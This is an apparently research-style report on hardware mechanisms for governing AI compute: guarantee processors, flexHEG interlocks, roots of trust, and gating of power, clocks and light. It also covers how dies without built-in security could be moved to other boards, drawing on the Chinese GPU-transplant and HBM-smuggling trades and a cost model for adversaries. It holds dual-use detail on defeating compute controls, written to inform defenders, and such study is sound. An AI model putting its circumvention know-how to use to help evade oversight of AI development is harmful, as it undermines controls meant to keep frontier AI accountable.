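# Tying AI compute dies without built-in security to a guarantee processor on the board

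## What a guarantee processor does, and what an unsecured die lacks

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers of the most capable AI models use them by the tens of thousands or more, and only a handful of firms can make them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that this makes hardware a promising place to apply rules on AI development. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy than data or algorithms, and their supply depends on TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design and a few makers of manufacturing equipment. The rules might cap the size of a training run or require a chip's owner to hold a current licence.

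In some proposals, a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor applies such rules. It sits next to the accelerator, monitors what the accelerator does, and can allow or stop its use. An enclosure around both chips keeps the owner from interfering. The arrangement is appealing largely because it requires little of the accelerator itself.

A guarantee processor on the board can't by itself control a chip that has been removed from that board. Some accelerators may have no security of their own and will compute for any board that supplies power, clocks and data in the right form. An owner who gets through the enclosure could move such a chip to a board with no guarantee processor and use it without any rules being enforced. Preventing this requires a binding, which is any arrangement meant to make the chip useless without its own board or guarantee processor. A binding survives removal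 if it still stops or limits use after the chip has left that board.

### Die, package, board and enclosure

The RNGD, an accelerator from the South Korean startup FuriosaAI, illustrates the parts of an AI chip. TSMC makes its die, the bare piece of silicon that does the computing, on a 5-nanometre process. FuriosaAI lists 256 megabytes of memory on the chip and 48 gigabytes of HBM3, a fast memory that comes in stacks. The package is the sealed part that holds the die and the memory stacks, and the manufacturer solders it to a printed circuit board. The board supplies power, clock signals, data and firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. The RNGD's board is a card that plugs into a server. According to Digital Today's *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD*, eight cards fill one of FuriosaAI's servers, and the finished chips go from TSMC to ASUS, which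 makes the cards, so each chip spends some time without a board.

A secure enclosure would add another layer of protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers enclosures around a single chip, a board, a server tray or a whole rack. Large enclosures are probably quicker to design, because they can follow standard tray or rack dimensions instead of fitting closely around a particular accelerator. But accelerators fail, and the more of them an enclosure holds, the sooner someone will have a legitimate reason to open it. A single breach also exposes everything inside. The enclosure must also allow for cooling. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must either be thin and conductive enough to fit under the cooling plate or let air or liquid pass through its wall.

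### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

A root of trust is a small circuit that holds keys and checks firmware or commands before the chip acts on them. One use is secure boot. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and when the chip powers up, the root of trust checks the signature and blocks anything that fails from running. A stored version number can also block old firmware that has a valid signature but known vulnerabilities.

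Attestation lets an outsider check what a chip is running. The chip takes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, signs them with its own private key, and sends the result to a verifier. The verifier compares the hashes with the manufacturer's published values. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine device and that nobody altered it on the way.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator, has all of this on the die. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, trace the protection of its trusted execution environment, a mode that keeps the rest of the machine from accessing the code and data in use, to an on-die root of trust. In the H100's generation, Hopper, and its successor, Blackwell, a dedicated security processor boots from read-only memory inside the GPU and establishes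 the chain of trust before any other firmware may run, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Each H100 also has its own key pair and certificate, and Nvidia runs a service that lets users check whether it has revoked a given chip.

None of this ties an H100 to its board. Firmware that Nvidia signed for one H100 board might well start on a home-made copy of that board. But Nvidia could use the on-die circuit to add a tie. It could sign firmware that requires a periodic licence, and the requirement would still apply if the die were moved to another board, because the circuit that imposes it is part of the die.

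Petrie and Aarne note that a physical attack, a precisely timed disturbance of a chip's voltage, can make a signature check pass when it should fail, unless the designers have protected against it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that face the most capable state attackers, calls for accelerators with an integrated root of trust, an identity fixed in hardware and secure key storage. It reports that commercial accelerators vary in what they offer, that Blackwell's memory isolation still depends on protections in the host's main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. So even the H100 family, which at least has security on the die that an attacker must defeat, falls short of what is needed against a state-level adversary.

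An unsecured die is a compute die with no root of trust. It holds no key, so a guarantee processor cannot confirm which die it is communicating with. The die also does not check the board that drives it, so it produces correct outputs from correct inputs regardless of who supplies them.

### The flexHEG design

The most fully developed proposal for a guarantee processor is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, builds on a concept of David Dalrymple's. The proposal is intended for states that want to restrain each other's AI programmes but cannot agree on an inspector. An open, auditable chip would take the inspector's place. It could certify, for instance, that a training run stayed below a given number of operations,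 without revealing the exact count or anything about the model.

To do that the guarantee processor needs to see the work. Petrie and Aarne go through five sources of information:

- the contents of the accelerator's memory, which show model weights and the state of the computation
- the instructions the accelerator receives
- traffic between accelerators
- performance counters, which tally operations and memory accesses
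- power consumption, which is hard to falsify without physical changes and can serve as a check on the rest

The processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and some computing power of its own. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, to spot-check results. To guard against a backdoor, they suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or fitting three processors from three manufacturers and having them vote.

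Petrie and colleagues treat control as an optional addition to observation. The owner, a regulator or a quorum of states could load a set of rules, and the guarantee processor would block work that breaks them. To prevent an owner from using an old set of rules indefinitely, it could also require a firmware update every three months or so and stop the accelerator if none arrives.

How firmly a guarantee processor can block anything depends on where it sits. The *flexHEG memo* (2024) proposed an "interlock", under which instructions must pass through the compliance processor before the compute processor can load them. Petrie and Aarne use the word for any flexHEG component on the accelerator's main data path. If the interlock is the only way into the accelerator, it can read everything that enters and block any of it. It can also encrypt outgoing data and, by controlling key exchange, identify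 which accelerators are working together. Identifying the group matters because a single accelerator may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplication.

An interlock could be a block on the compute die, a separate small die beside it, part of the memory stack, or a relay further out on the board or network. The closer it sits to the die, the faster it must be. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes a second over the server connection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, against 3% for the links to other GPUs and 0.5% for the server connection. An interlock further from the die would therefore need less computing power. For a quick deployment, they favour the network interface controller, which connects a server to the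 wider data centre, because other manufacturers can supply it and Amazon already uses its own as a security boundary. It can also read the accelerator's memory, though a sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false readings.

An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which Petrie and Aarne count as a benefit. It requires little knowledge of the chip's internals and little trust in them, so designers could adapt it quickly to new kinds of accelerator. This is probably the only option for a chip whose maker never thought about governance. But an interlock outside the die is the only path to the accelerator because of how the board is wired. The die itself doesn't depend on the guarantee processor, so it could work without one on a board wired differently.

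### Integrated and retrofitted versions

Petrie and Aarne distinguish flexHEG hardware that the manufacturer builds into the accelerator from hardware added afterwards. Building it into the main chip gives the best security. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to alter, and nobody can divert dies from the factory before the guarantee processor is added, because both are made with the same mask. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an extreme version of this approach, with thousands of independent security blocks spread through each accelerator.

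Changing the chip designs takes time and requires the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take one to four years to get the changes into all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole transition would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years. Retrofitting is faster and can cover existing accelerators. It might involve adding a device in a spare expansion slot, or replacing the network controller or the module that manages the server.

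The two acknowledge that retrofitted hardware "may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator", and they offer a retrofitted enclosure as a potential defence. They also say that parts added after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security. This weakness affects only one of an H100's several layers of security, whereas the enclosure is the only layer an unsecured die has. A die that someone diverts between the foundry and the card maker has no enclosure either.

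Their "integrated" category covers the printed circuit board as well as the main chip, so it includes a guarantee processor that the manufacturer solders to the board at the factory. That processor is still a separate part, and someone can take an unsecured die off the board without it. How easily the die can be separated from the check depends much more on whether the check is on the die, or at least sealed in the package with it, than on who installed it or when.

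### Three kinds of die that may be unsecured

O'Gara and colleagues caution against fitting governance mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, because more and more companies are designing their own. Three kinds of newer design may lack built-in security, for different reasons.

Digital chips from startups use the same sort of logic as a GPU, so they can include a root of trust if their designers choose to spend time and money on it. These chips are now commercial products. d-Matrix (2026) announced in June that its Corsair accelerator was in full production and would begin shipping in volume to large cloud companies and frontier laboratories.

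In an analog in-memory chip, the cells that store a model's weights also do the multiplying. A cell may hold a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies input voltages to a grid of these cells, the currents add up along each wire, and converters at the edge turn the sums into digital numbers. The grid has no logic for checking a signature, though designers could include some in the digital circuits around it. Many of these dies also need calibration settings specific to each die, which a guarantee processor could at least withhold.

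Unusual chips can also be awkward to monitor while they are still on their boards. Neuromorphic chips, a related family, also put memory and computation in the same place but work with discrete spikes, as nerve cells do. Regulators tend to measure training in floating-point operations. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that this measure fails for hardware that computes only when a spike arrives. Some neuromorphic chips also keep changing their own weights as they run. Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example of a guarantee is a count of floating-point operations, so a neuromorphic accelerator would need a different guarantee.

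Photonic chips compute with light and depend heavily on the equipment around them. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of designs in which a laser supplies light of many frequencies, modulators mix them under radio signals of up to almost a watt, a programmable filter applies the weights, and converters link the result to digital electronics. An optical die that only guides and mixes light has no digital logic, so any root of trust would have to be in the companion electronics. Some groups are working to build the electronics and optics together, and the combined part could carry its own root of trust. Where the two are separate, an adversary could keep the optical die and throw away the electronics that held the key, but would then need replacement electronics good enough to drive the optics. Those may be harder to build than replacement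 electronics for a digital chip.

### What the documents say about security

Several accelerators sold or used in 2025 and 2026 have a published statement about security. *EnclaveX* (2026) also lists AI accelerators that support trusted execution environments.

| Product | Stated security | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | On-die root of trust, trusted execution environment, attestation | Islam and colleagues |
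| Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Security processor that boots from read-only memory inside the GPU | Linux kernel documentation |
| Graphcore IPU | Trusted execution environment | *EnclaveX* |
| Ambarella CV52S | Secure boot with Arm's TrustZone | Islam and colleagues |
| IBM Telum (server processor with an AI accelerator on the chip) | Trusted execution environment, firmware-based access controls | Islam and colleagues |
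| FuriosaAI RNGD | Secure boot with root of trust | FuriosaAI |

The RNGD comes from a startup, which is a reason not to assume that every startup chip is an unsecured die. But the chip's entry in FuriosaAI's specification is just "Yes", which leaves open whether the root of trust is on the compute die or elsewhere on the card. A die removed from the card keeps the root of trust only if it is on the die. FuriosaAI's *Introducing Furiosa NXT RNGD Server* also advertises secure boot, a trusted platform module (a standard security chip for computers) and attestation by the server's management controller, but these features stay in the server when someone removes a card.

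A chip may have a root of trust even if no public source mentions one, because its designer may leave the feature out of the data sheet or disclose it only to customers. Islam and colleagues observe that Groq's language processing units and SambaNova's SN40L were "not yet explored from a security perspective", which describes the state of research and does not show that the chips lack a root of trust. For an analog or photonic product in particular, a regulator would have to ask the vendor whether it has one and then test the answer.

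A startup that wants a root of trust can use an existing open design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) presents an open-source block for data-centre chips, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that anyone may build into a design. Work on it continues, and the programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for an October summit includes a talk on testing version 2.2. OpenTitan is another open design, and Petrie and Aarne mention both as possible foundations for the guarantee processor itself. Either design could therefore sit beside the compute die or inside it, but it would stay with the die after removal only if it were inside. It must be built in before the die is manufactured, so this option doesn't help with existing dies.

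### Verifying past use and limiting future use

How much this matters depends on what the guarantee is for. One aim is to verify what an accelerator has done. The owner wants to show a regulator or a treaty partner that its training runs kept to the rules, and the guarantee processor signs a statement saying they did. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure, which lets an inspector see that somebody opened it, is enough for this purpose. If the owner removes a die, the inspector will find a broken seal or an empty place on a board and can infer tampering. The enclosure has to make tampering with many devices hard to hide, which it can do without stopping a removed die from working.

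The other aim is to limit what an accelerator can do in future, even if its owner later decides to break the agreement. Tamper evidence cannot do this, because an owner who has openly left a treaty does not mind leaving broken seals if the removed die still computes. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which reacts to being opened by permanently disabling the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the guarantee.

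*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed an enclosure that, by default, would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator when it detected tampering. By 2025, wiping was still standard, but disabling the chip had become optional. That change is reasonable for verification, because a device that has lost its signing key can no longer issue false certificates. But wiping the key doesn't stop an unsecured die from working, because the die never needed the key.

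### Three levels of adversary

O'Gara and colleagues adopt a 2024 classification by Onni Aarne and colleagues, which divides the contexts in which such hardware might operate into three types. In minimally adversarial contexts, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial contexts, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In openly adversarial contexts, they will spend very heavily and are indifferent to discovery. O'Gara and colleagues add that most past work on chip security protected users from outsiders, whereas here the attacker may be the user, who has the hardware on the premises.

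Petrie and Aarne's scenarios fit this scale fairly well. A company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary with limited means. It fears whistleblowers, so it can involve only a few trusted employees, though the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens. Such a company might tamper with a small number of devices and report them as lost. This is worrying for unsecured dies, because each "lost" accelerator could be running on another board. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, but inspections and foreign intelligence services still constrain it. A state that openly breaks the treaty could put thousands of experts on the problem and then set up a routine process for its whole stock of accelerators.

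The amount of hardware an attacker needs also depends on the goal. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights. To escape a licensing rule and train a frontier model, a state might have to free thousands or millions of accelerators. At that scale, it matters a great deal whether an obstacle imposes a one-off cost for a whole design or a per-die cost that recurs for every die. A secure enclosure imposes some of both. Petrie and Aarne believe that state attackers can likely get through the best enclosures available, and they find it difficult to estimate how much each further device would cost the attacker.

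## How chips are removed and reused today, and what reuse costs

Workshops in China have been commercially moving chips from Nvidia's gaming cards to new boards since at least 2023. Their work gives some idea of how hard it would be to move a chip to a new board after breaking into a secure enclosure, and of how the cost per chip falls when an adversary has thousands of them. Breaking into the enclosure may itself be difficult, but this trade is no evidence of how well one would hold up, because gaming cards don't have one.

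### Three levels of removal

The easiest way to remove a chip is to take its whole board out of the enclosure. This leaves the solder joints intact, so the board should still work unless the enclosure has disabled something. The risk is mostly mechanical damage, which can happen even when a product isn't designed to resist opening. In Tom's Hardware's *‘Never in your life buy a 5090 Founders Edition’*, a repair technician examines one of Nvidia's own RTX 5090 gaming cards, which had stopped putting out video after a water-cooling block was installed. The technician found a damaged internal connector, for which there was apparently no replacement part, and declared the card unrepairable.

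Taking the package off its board, which is what people usually mean by desoldering a chip, is harder. The solder joints are hidden underneath the package, and all of them have to melt before it comes away. Too much heat can warp the package or damage the silicon, and too much force can tear the metal pads. Repair shops still do it. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) covers independent shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead boards of GPUs under a US export ban. A dead board may therefore still carry a working die.

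The hardest removal takes a die or a memory stack out of its package. Connections inside a package are much finer than those beneath it, hardened resin often fills the gaps, and the silicon is thin and brittle. Workshops in Shenzhen do this with memory stacks, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, and they break many of them. A part that survives needs a new package before anyone can use it, which takes the equipment of a packaging firm. A package that comes off a board in one piece needs only another board. (News reports about gaming cards often have workers removing the "die" or the "silicon", but what they move is the package with the die still inside.)

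How an adversary has to remove the accelerator depends on where the guarantee processor is. If the guarantee processor was retrofitted into the server's network controller or a spare expansion slot, the adversary only has to take the accelerator's board out of the enclosure. If it is on the same board as the accelerator, the adversary has to take the accelerator's package off the board. If the manufacturer sealed both into one package, they come off the board together, and the adversary has to separate them or bypass the guarantee processor inside the package.

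### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

The trade exists because gaming cards fit badly into servers. A cooler with three fans can make a card as thick as four expansion slots, and it releases most of the heat inside the case. A card with a single "blower" fan takes up two slots and pushes the hot air out of the back, so several fit side by side. US export rules have also kept Nvidia's best accelerators from Chinese buyers, and rebuilt gaming cards partly replace them.

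Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes a Baidu forum user's November 2023 visit to a factory that was converting the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card. Workers took the GPU and memory chips off each card and put them on a new board, a "special reference" design with a blower cooler. The empty boards and old coolers were sold second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. The factory had reportedly received its cards before the export ban, after which the price of an RTX 4090 in China rose above $2,700.

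A factory manager told the Financial Times that the factory took apart about 1,000 Nvidia gaming cards in November 2023 and about 4,000 in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that hadn't stockpiled enough data-centre accelerators before the rules tightened in October 2023. Factories had also begun buying batches of the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version for the Chinese market, to see whether it was worth converting. The figures come from one manager at one factory, but if they are roughly right, the work can't depend on a few people with rare skills, because output grew fourfold in a month.

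By 2025 some of the work had moved to automated production lines. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video from the Chinese site Bilibili in which robotic arms, placement machines and automatic soldering equipment transfer the RTX 5090's GPU and memory to two-slot boards. Wccftech reports that the company tests each card before taking it apart, so it doesn't waste effort on dead GPUs, and puts its output at "probably" thousands of cards. According to TechRadar, the transplanted GPUs "function identically". This is plausible because the silicon is the same, but TechRadar gives no measurements, and a smaller cooler might well reduce the speed a card can sustain.

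The hardware site HKEPC posted more footage on 23 October 2026. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) gives the fullest description of it. Dozens of RTX 5090s lie on the benches, including cards from ASUS, Gigabyte and PNY and Nvidia's Founders Edition. Workers remove the coolers, desolder the GPUs and memory chips, and transfer them to new boards made for servers. HKEPC adds that the workshop runs graphics loads and stability checks on the finished cards before packing them.

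This footage is good evidence that the transplants happen, but it reveals little about how many. Tom's Hardware reported on it on 24 October and estimated that factories convert thousands of cards a day, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026). That estimate depends on the leaked video. Kicevski (2026), in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks*, points out that the video doesn't establish how many cards the workshop handles or how much the workshop contributes to the RTX 5090 shortage. Tangermann (2026), in *Leaked Video Shows China Taking Apart Thousands of RTX 5090s*, adds that nobody can say with confidence where the rebuilt cards go, because they pass through so many middlemen. Pictures of this trade also need some caution. TechRadar has warned that the photographs behind another story, about server builders buying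 RTX 5090s by the pallet, may be AI-generated. The 2023 figure of 4,000 cards a month from one factory is a safer basis for judging what is possible.

Some stripped cards may be resold as whole ones. *User Receives MSI RTX 5090 With GPU And VRAM Chips Torn Off* (Khan, 2025) describes a buyer whose card from Amazon had no GPU or memory. Khan suggests that it came from one of these workshops, but this is a guess. An empty card can evidently pass for a full one until someone opens it, which matters for inspectors who count accelerators.

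The workshops do all this work to make a thinner card. Tom's Hardware notes that an RTX 4090 already runs AI software in its original form, so the customers are mostly paying to fit more GPUs into a rack. Someone whose accelerators are useless under a guarantee processor would have a much stronger reason to pay for the same work.

### Why the GPU's own security doesn't prevent reuse

The GPU in an RTX 5090 has built-in security. Like others in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it contains its own root of trust. News coverage of the trade doesn't discuss security features, including which checks the older RTX 4090 performs. The RTX 5090 is therefore the better test case, and it runs on boards that Nvidia had no part in making.

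The transplants probably work because the workshops use genuine firmware, which passes the signature check on any board. To prevent transplants, Nvidia would have to pair each GPU with its board so that it wouldn't work on any other. Nvidia apparently hasn't done this for gaming cards, and it has little commercial reason to.

At least one of these GPUs can also run with a set of memory chips that its original card didn't have. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted*, mentions RTX 4090s that Chinese factories have rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the normal amount.

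Claims about the RTX 5090 go further but are less reliable. Mujtaba reports a version with 128 gigabytes of memory for $13,200. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* covers a listing for a 96-gigabyte version at under $4,000, about 65% of the price of an unmodified card. A seller would need a very cheap source of GPUs to triple the memory and still charge so little. The listing also doesn't prove that anyone received a working card.

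The workshops have never had to defeat pairing, so their success is not evidence that pairing would fail. It does show that secure boot does not make a chip safe from reuse. An unsecured die would be even easier to reuse, because an adversary could write new firmware for it from scratch.

### Memory stacks pried out of their packages

The GPU workshops do not open the package. In late 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* revealed a separate trade in which people take packages apart to recover the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside.

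One reported method of smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exploits a gap in US export rules. Since December 2024 the United States has required a licence to ship fast HBM to China on its own. The rule doesn't cover memory that shares a package with a processor, as long as processing is the package's dominant function. Regulators judge such a package by its processing performance. According to TechRadar's account of the investigation, smugglers order memory from Samsung and SK hynix, have packaging firms mount it beside a processor too weak for data-centre use, and export the result as an ordinary processor. Workshops in Shenzhen then pry off the stacks, throw the processors away and sell the memory for about $4,000 a stack.

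TechRadar, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that heat can warp or crack the stacks and that failure rates are high, though the margins seem large enough for the workshops to carry on. The reports give no failure rate, but if half the stacks broke, for illustration, a workshop would still take in an average of $2,000 for every stack it started with.

In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip-design company, was having older HBM packaged with a cheap processor and sent to China, where buyers could desolder the memory. Faraday denied breaking export rules. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

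If The Information's sources are right, Wang was wrong, at least about the newer HBM3E stacks that the Shenzhen workshops handle. The price is some reason to believe the sources, because buyers probably wouldn't keep paying $4,000 for stacks that never worked. Wang may have meant that recovery was too unreliable to be worthwhile. That would have been more defensible, but HBM is now valuable enough that even unreliable recovery is worthwhile.

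Taking the compute die out of an ordinary accelerator may be harder than taking the memory out of the smugglers' packages. The smugglers commission these packages themselves, so they can presumably choose a construction that makes the memory easier to remove. The maker of a governed accelerator would choose one that makes removal harder. The smugglers also don't care whether the processor survives, but an adversary who wants to reuse the compute die needs it to survive.

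Still, the case matters for any design that seals the guarantee processor into the package with the compute die. The shared package forces an adversary into the hardest kind of removal, which destroys some of the dies. But people already open packages commercially when the contents are worth a few thousand dollars, and an AI accelerator is worth at least that much. A designer should therefore assume that a shared package makes removal more expensive but still possible.

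### What a rarer die lacks

Someone trying to reuse a startup's accelerator, or an analog or photonic one, would start with fewer advantages than the GPU workshops.

How easily a removed chip can be reused depends partly on software. Nvidia offers its drivers to anyone, and a great deal of AI software runs on its GPUs. A rebuilt RTX 5090 can run the same software as an original one. A startup may give its drivers and compiler only to customers, and fewer outsiders will know how they work.

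The workshops also had a board to copy, because companies such as Manli and MSI were already selling blower versions of the RTX 4090. For a startup's chip, the only board in existence may be the one the startup designed. With a photonic die, getting light in and out with great precision is a bigger problem for the adversary than the board. An analog die may again need the calibration settings specific to it after the move.

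GPU workshops can also ruin some cards while learning, then apply what they learn to thousands of identical ones. This advantage has shrunk a little because the RTX 5090 is now scarce. According to Fox and Lion's summary, Nvidia is reportedly halting production, but Tangermann reports that the company denies this and blames a constrained supply chain. A company with 200 photonic accelerators can spare far fewer for practice, since each one it breaks is half a percent of its stock.

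These gaps are smaller for an owner than for a thief. An owner who bought the accelerators legitimately already has the drivers. Each accelerator also arrives on a working board, which engineers can measure and copy once they have opened the enclosure. A state could get help from the startup's former employees or from the firm that assembled the cards. The startup also has strong commercial reasons to close the gaps itself, by publishing its software, licensing its board design to more manufacturers and selling as many chips as it can. Such gaps are probably the main protection some unsecured dies have now, but a regulator shouldn't count on them lasting.

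### One-off and per-die costs

A simple model shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an adversary removes N dies of the same design from their boards, and a fraction y of them, the yield, works afterwards. The adversary pays a fixed cost F once for the whole design, which covers working out how the old board drove the die, designing a new board, adapting the firmware and drivers, and setting up a workshop. The adversary also pays a cost c for each die, which includes labour, parts for the new board, testing, and opening that particular enclosure.

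The adversary spends F + cN in all and ends up with N×y working dies. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per working die = F/(N×y) + c/y

To illustrate with invented numbers, if F is $5 million, c is $400 and y is 0.8, an adversary with 5,000 dies gets 4,000 working ones. Each working die then costs $1,750, of which $1,250 is its share of the one-off cost and $500 is the per-die cost. With only 100 dies, the same $5 million is spread over 80 working ones, and each costs $63,000.

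The next table shows what happens to these illustrative figures when a defender makes one part of the work harder.

| Change | 100 dies | 5,000 dies | 100,000 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $63,000 | $1,750 | $563 |
| F ten times higher ($50 million) | $625,500 | $13,000 | $1,125 |
| c ten times higher ($4,000) | $67,500 | $6,250 | $5,063 |
| Yield down from 0.8 to 0.2 | $252,000 | $7,000 | $2,250 |

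Raising the one-off cost, F, works very well against an adversary with 100 dies and badly against one with 100,000. The adversary with 100,000 dies has to find another $45 million, but that adds only $563 to the cost of each working die. With a million dies, it would add about $56. Raising the per-die cost, c, adds $4,500 to the cost of each working die at any scale, though this makes little difference at 100 dies, where the one-off cost dominates. With these numbers, the two measures are equally effective at 12,500 dies, and above that raising c is the better defence.

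An undocumented interface between board and die is a typical measure that raises only F. A skilled team might need a year to work out the signals, but they are the same for every die of that design. A single key shared by the whole product line has the same weakness, because an adversary who extracts it once has the key to every unit. Since a board design is a set of files, a second adversary can also buy or steal it for much less than F.

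Whether a given cost is high enough depends on the price of getting the same computing power some other way. *Canadian scalper places 40+ Nvidia RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a price of over $6,600 a card in November 2026, more than three times Nvidia's list price of $1,999. If a substitute for the die in the example also cost $6,600, reuse would become cheaper at a little over 1,000 dies. Making F ten times higher would move that point to about 10,000 dies, which might be enough to deter a company but wouldn't stop a state with a large fleet. If c were above $5,280, c/y alone would exceed $6,600, and reuse would never be cheaper for any number of dies. A state under an embargo may be unable to buy a substitute at any ordinary price, in which case reuse would have to cost much more to deter it.

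Yield appears in both terms, so lowering it raises the cost at every scale. A lower yield also means less computing power. At a yield of 0.8, one die is lost for every four that work. If each die could otherwise be sold for $6,600, that loss adds $1,650 to the cost of each working die, almost as much as the $1,750 in the 5,000-die example. An adversary who can't sell the dies or use them any other way might ignore that added cost, but would still lose a fifth of their computing power. At a yield of 0.2, only 20,000 dies out of 100,000 would be left, and spending more on boards would not recover the others.

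The model treats F, c and y as fixed, which somewhat overstates how well the defender is protected. Yield normally improves with practice, and an adversary with enough dies can spend more upfront to lower the cost of each one, as the automated RTX 5090 lines seem to do by replacing hand work with machines. A per-die cost that comes from fiddly but repetitive labour will therefore shrink as the operation grows. The cost falls less when each die presents a new problem, such as a secret unique to that die, because solving it for one die doesn't help with the next.

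## Gating power, clocks and light

A guarantee processor can stop an unsecured die by cutting off something the die needs from its board. Engineers call this gating. It is probably the simplest control available, because every chip needs power and most need a clock, even if they were designed without governance in mind. Gating works well as an off-switch while the enclosure is intact, but it can't stop a die that someone has moved to another board.

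### Switching a die on and off

An accelerator starts up in a fixed order. The server supplies power, often at 12 or 48 volts, and regulators on the board convert it to the much lower voltages the die uses. Each regulator has an enable pin that turns it on or off. The guarantee processor keeps the regulators off until it has a valid authorisation, such as a current licence. It then enables them and waits for the voltages to settle. Next it connects the reference clock, a steady signal from an oscillator on the board. The die multiplies the frequency of this signal to make its faster internal clocks. Meanwhile, a reset signal holds the die's circuits in a known starting state. Once the guarantee processor releases the reset, the die begins to load its firmware.

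When the authorisation lapses, the guarantee processor reverses these steps. It asserts the reset to halt the computation, stops the clock and turns off the regulators. It should probably warn the owner first, because cutting the power erases the die's ordinary memory, and a training run would have to restart from its last saved copy. Petrie and Aarne include control over the accelerator's use among their design goals for flexHEG, partly because it lets the guarantee processor enforce a rule without destroying anything.

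The gate should cut the power by default and keep it on only with a recent authorisation. This is safer than waiting for an order to turn off. Petrie, writing about off-switches inside the chip, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The same is true of a board.

A retrofitted gate could use the server's management controller, which can usually turn the whole server on and off. But *SoK*, a 2025 survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, describes these controllers as highly privileged and poorly secured. Typical ones load their firmware without checking a signature, so an owner could replace the firmware, including the rule for when the server may run. A management controller would therefore need secure boot to serve as a gate.

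### Light, bias and temperature

A guarantee processor can gate more things on a photonic die. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built an optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs, described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. A separately packaged laser source supplies light at several wavelengths. Modulators on the die encode numbers by absorbing more or less of that light, and photodiodes turn the results into electrical currents. The modulators work around a steady voltage, or bias, of 2 volts, and the photodiodes need a bias of 3 volts.

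A guarantee processor could turn off the laser, the bias voltages or both. Without light, the die has no signal to compute with. With the wrong bias, the modulators no longer respond in proportion to their inputs, so the results are wrong.

The guarantee processor could also gate temperature control. The US company Lightmatter's photonic processor, described in *A New Kind of Computer*, needs active control of each of its roughly one million optical elements because they are so sensitive to temperature and other conditions. *Seamless optical cloud computing across edge-metro network for generative AI* also reports that its photonic chip needs temperature controllers for stable long-term operation. Turning off temperature control would work poorly as the main switch, since accuracy would probably drift for a while before the die became useless.

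Some photonic chips also lose their settings without power. The design in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) uses 1,562 small heaters to tune its optical elements, which return to their untuned state when the heaters cool. The heaters use 7.81 of the system's estimated 14.1 watts. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes other designs, which store weights in materials that keep their state without power. Gating stops such a die but leaves the model's weights on it, so anyone who removes the die may also get the model.

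### What the gate depends on

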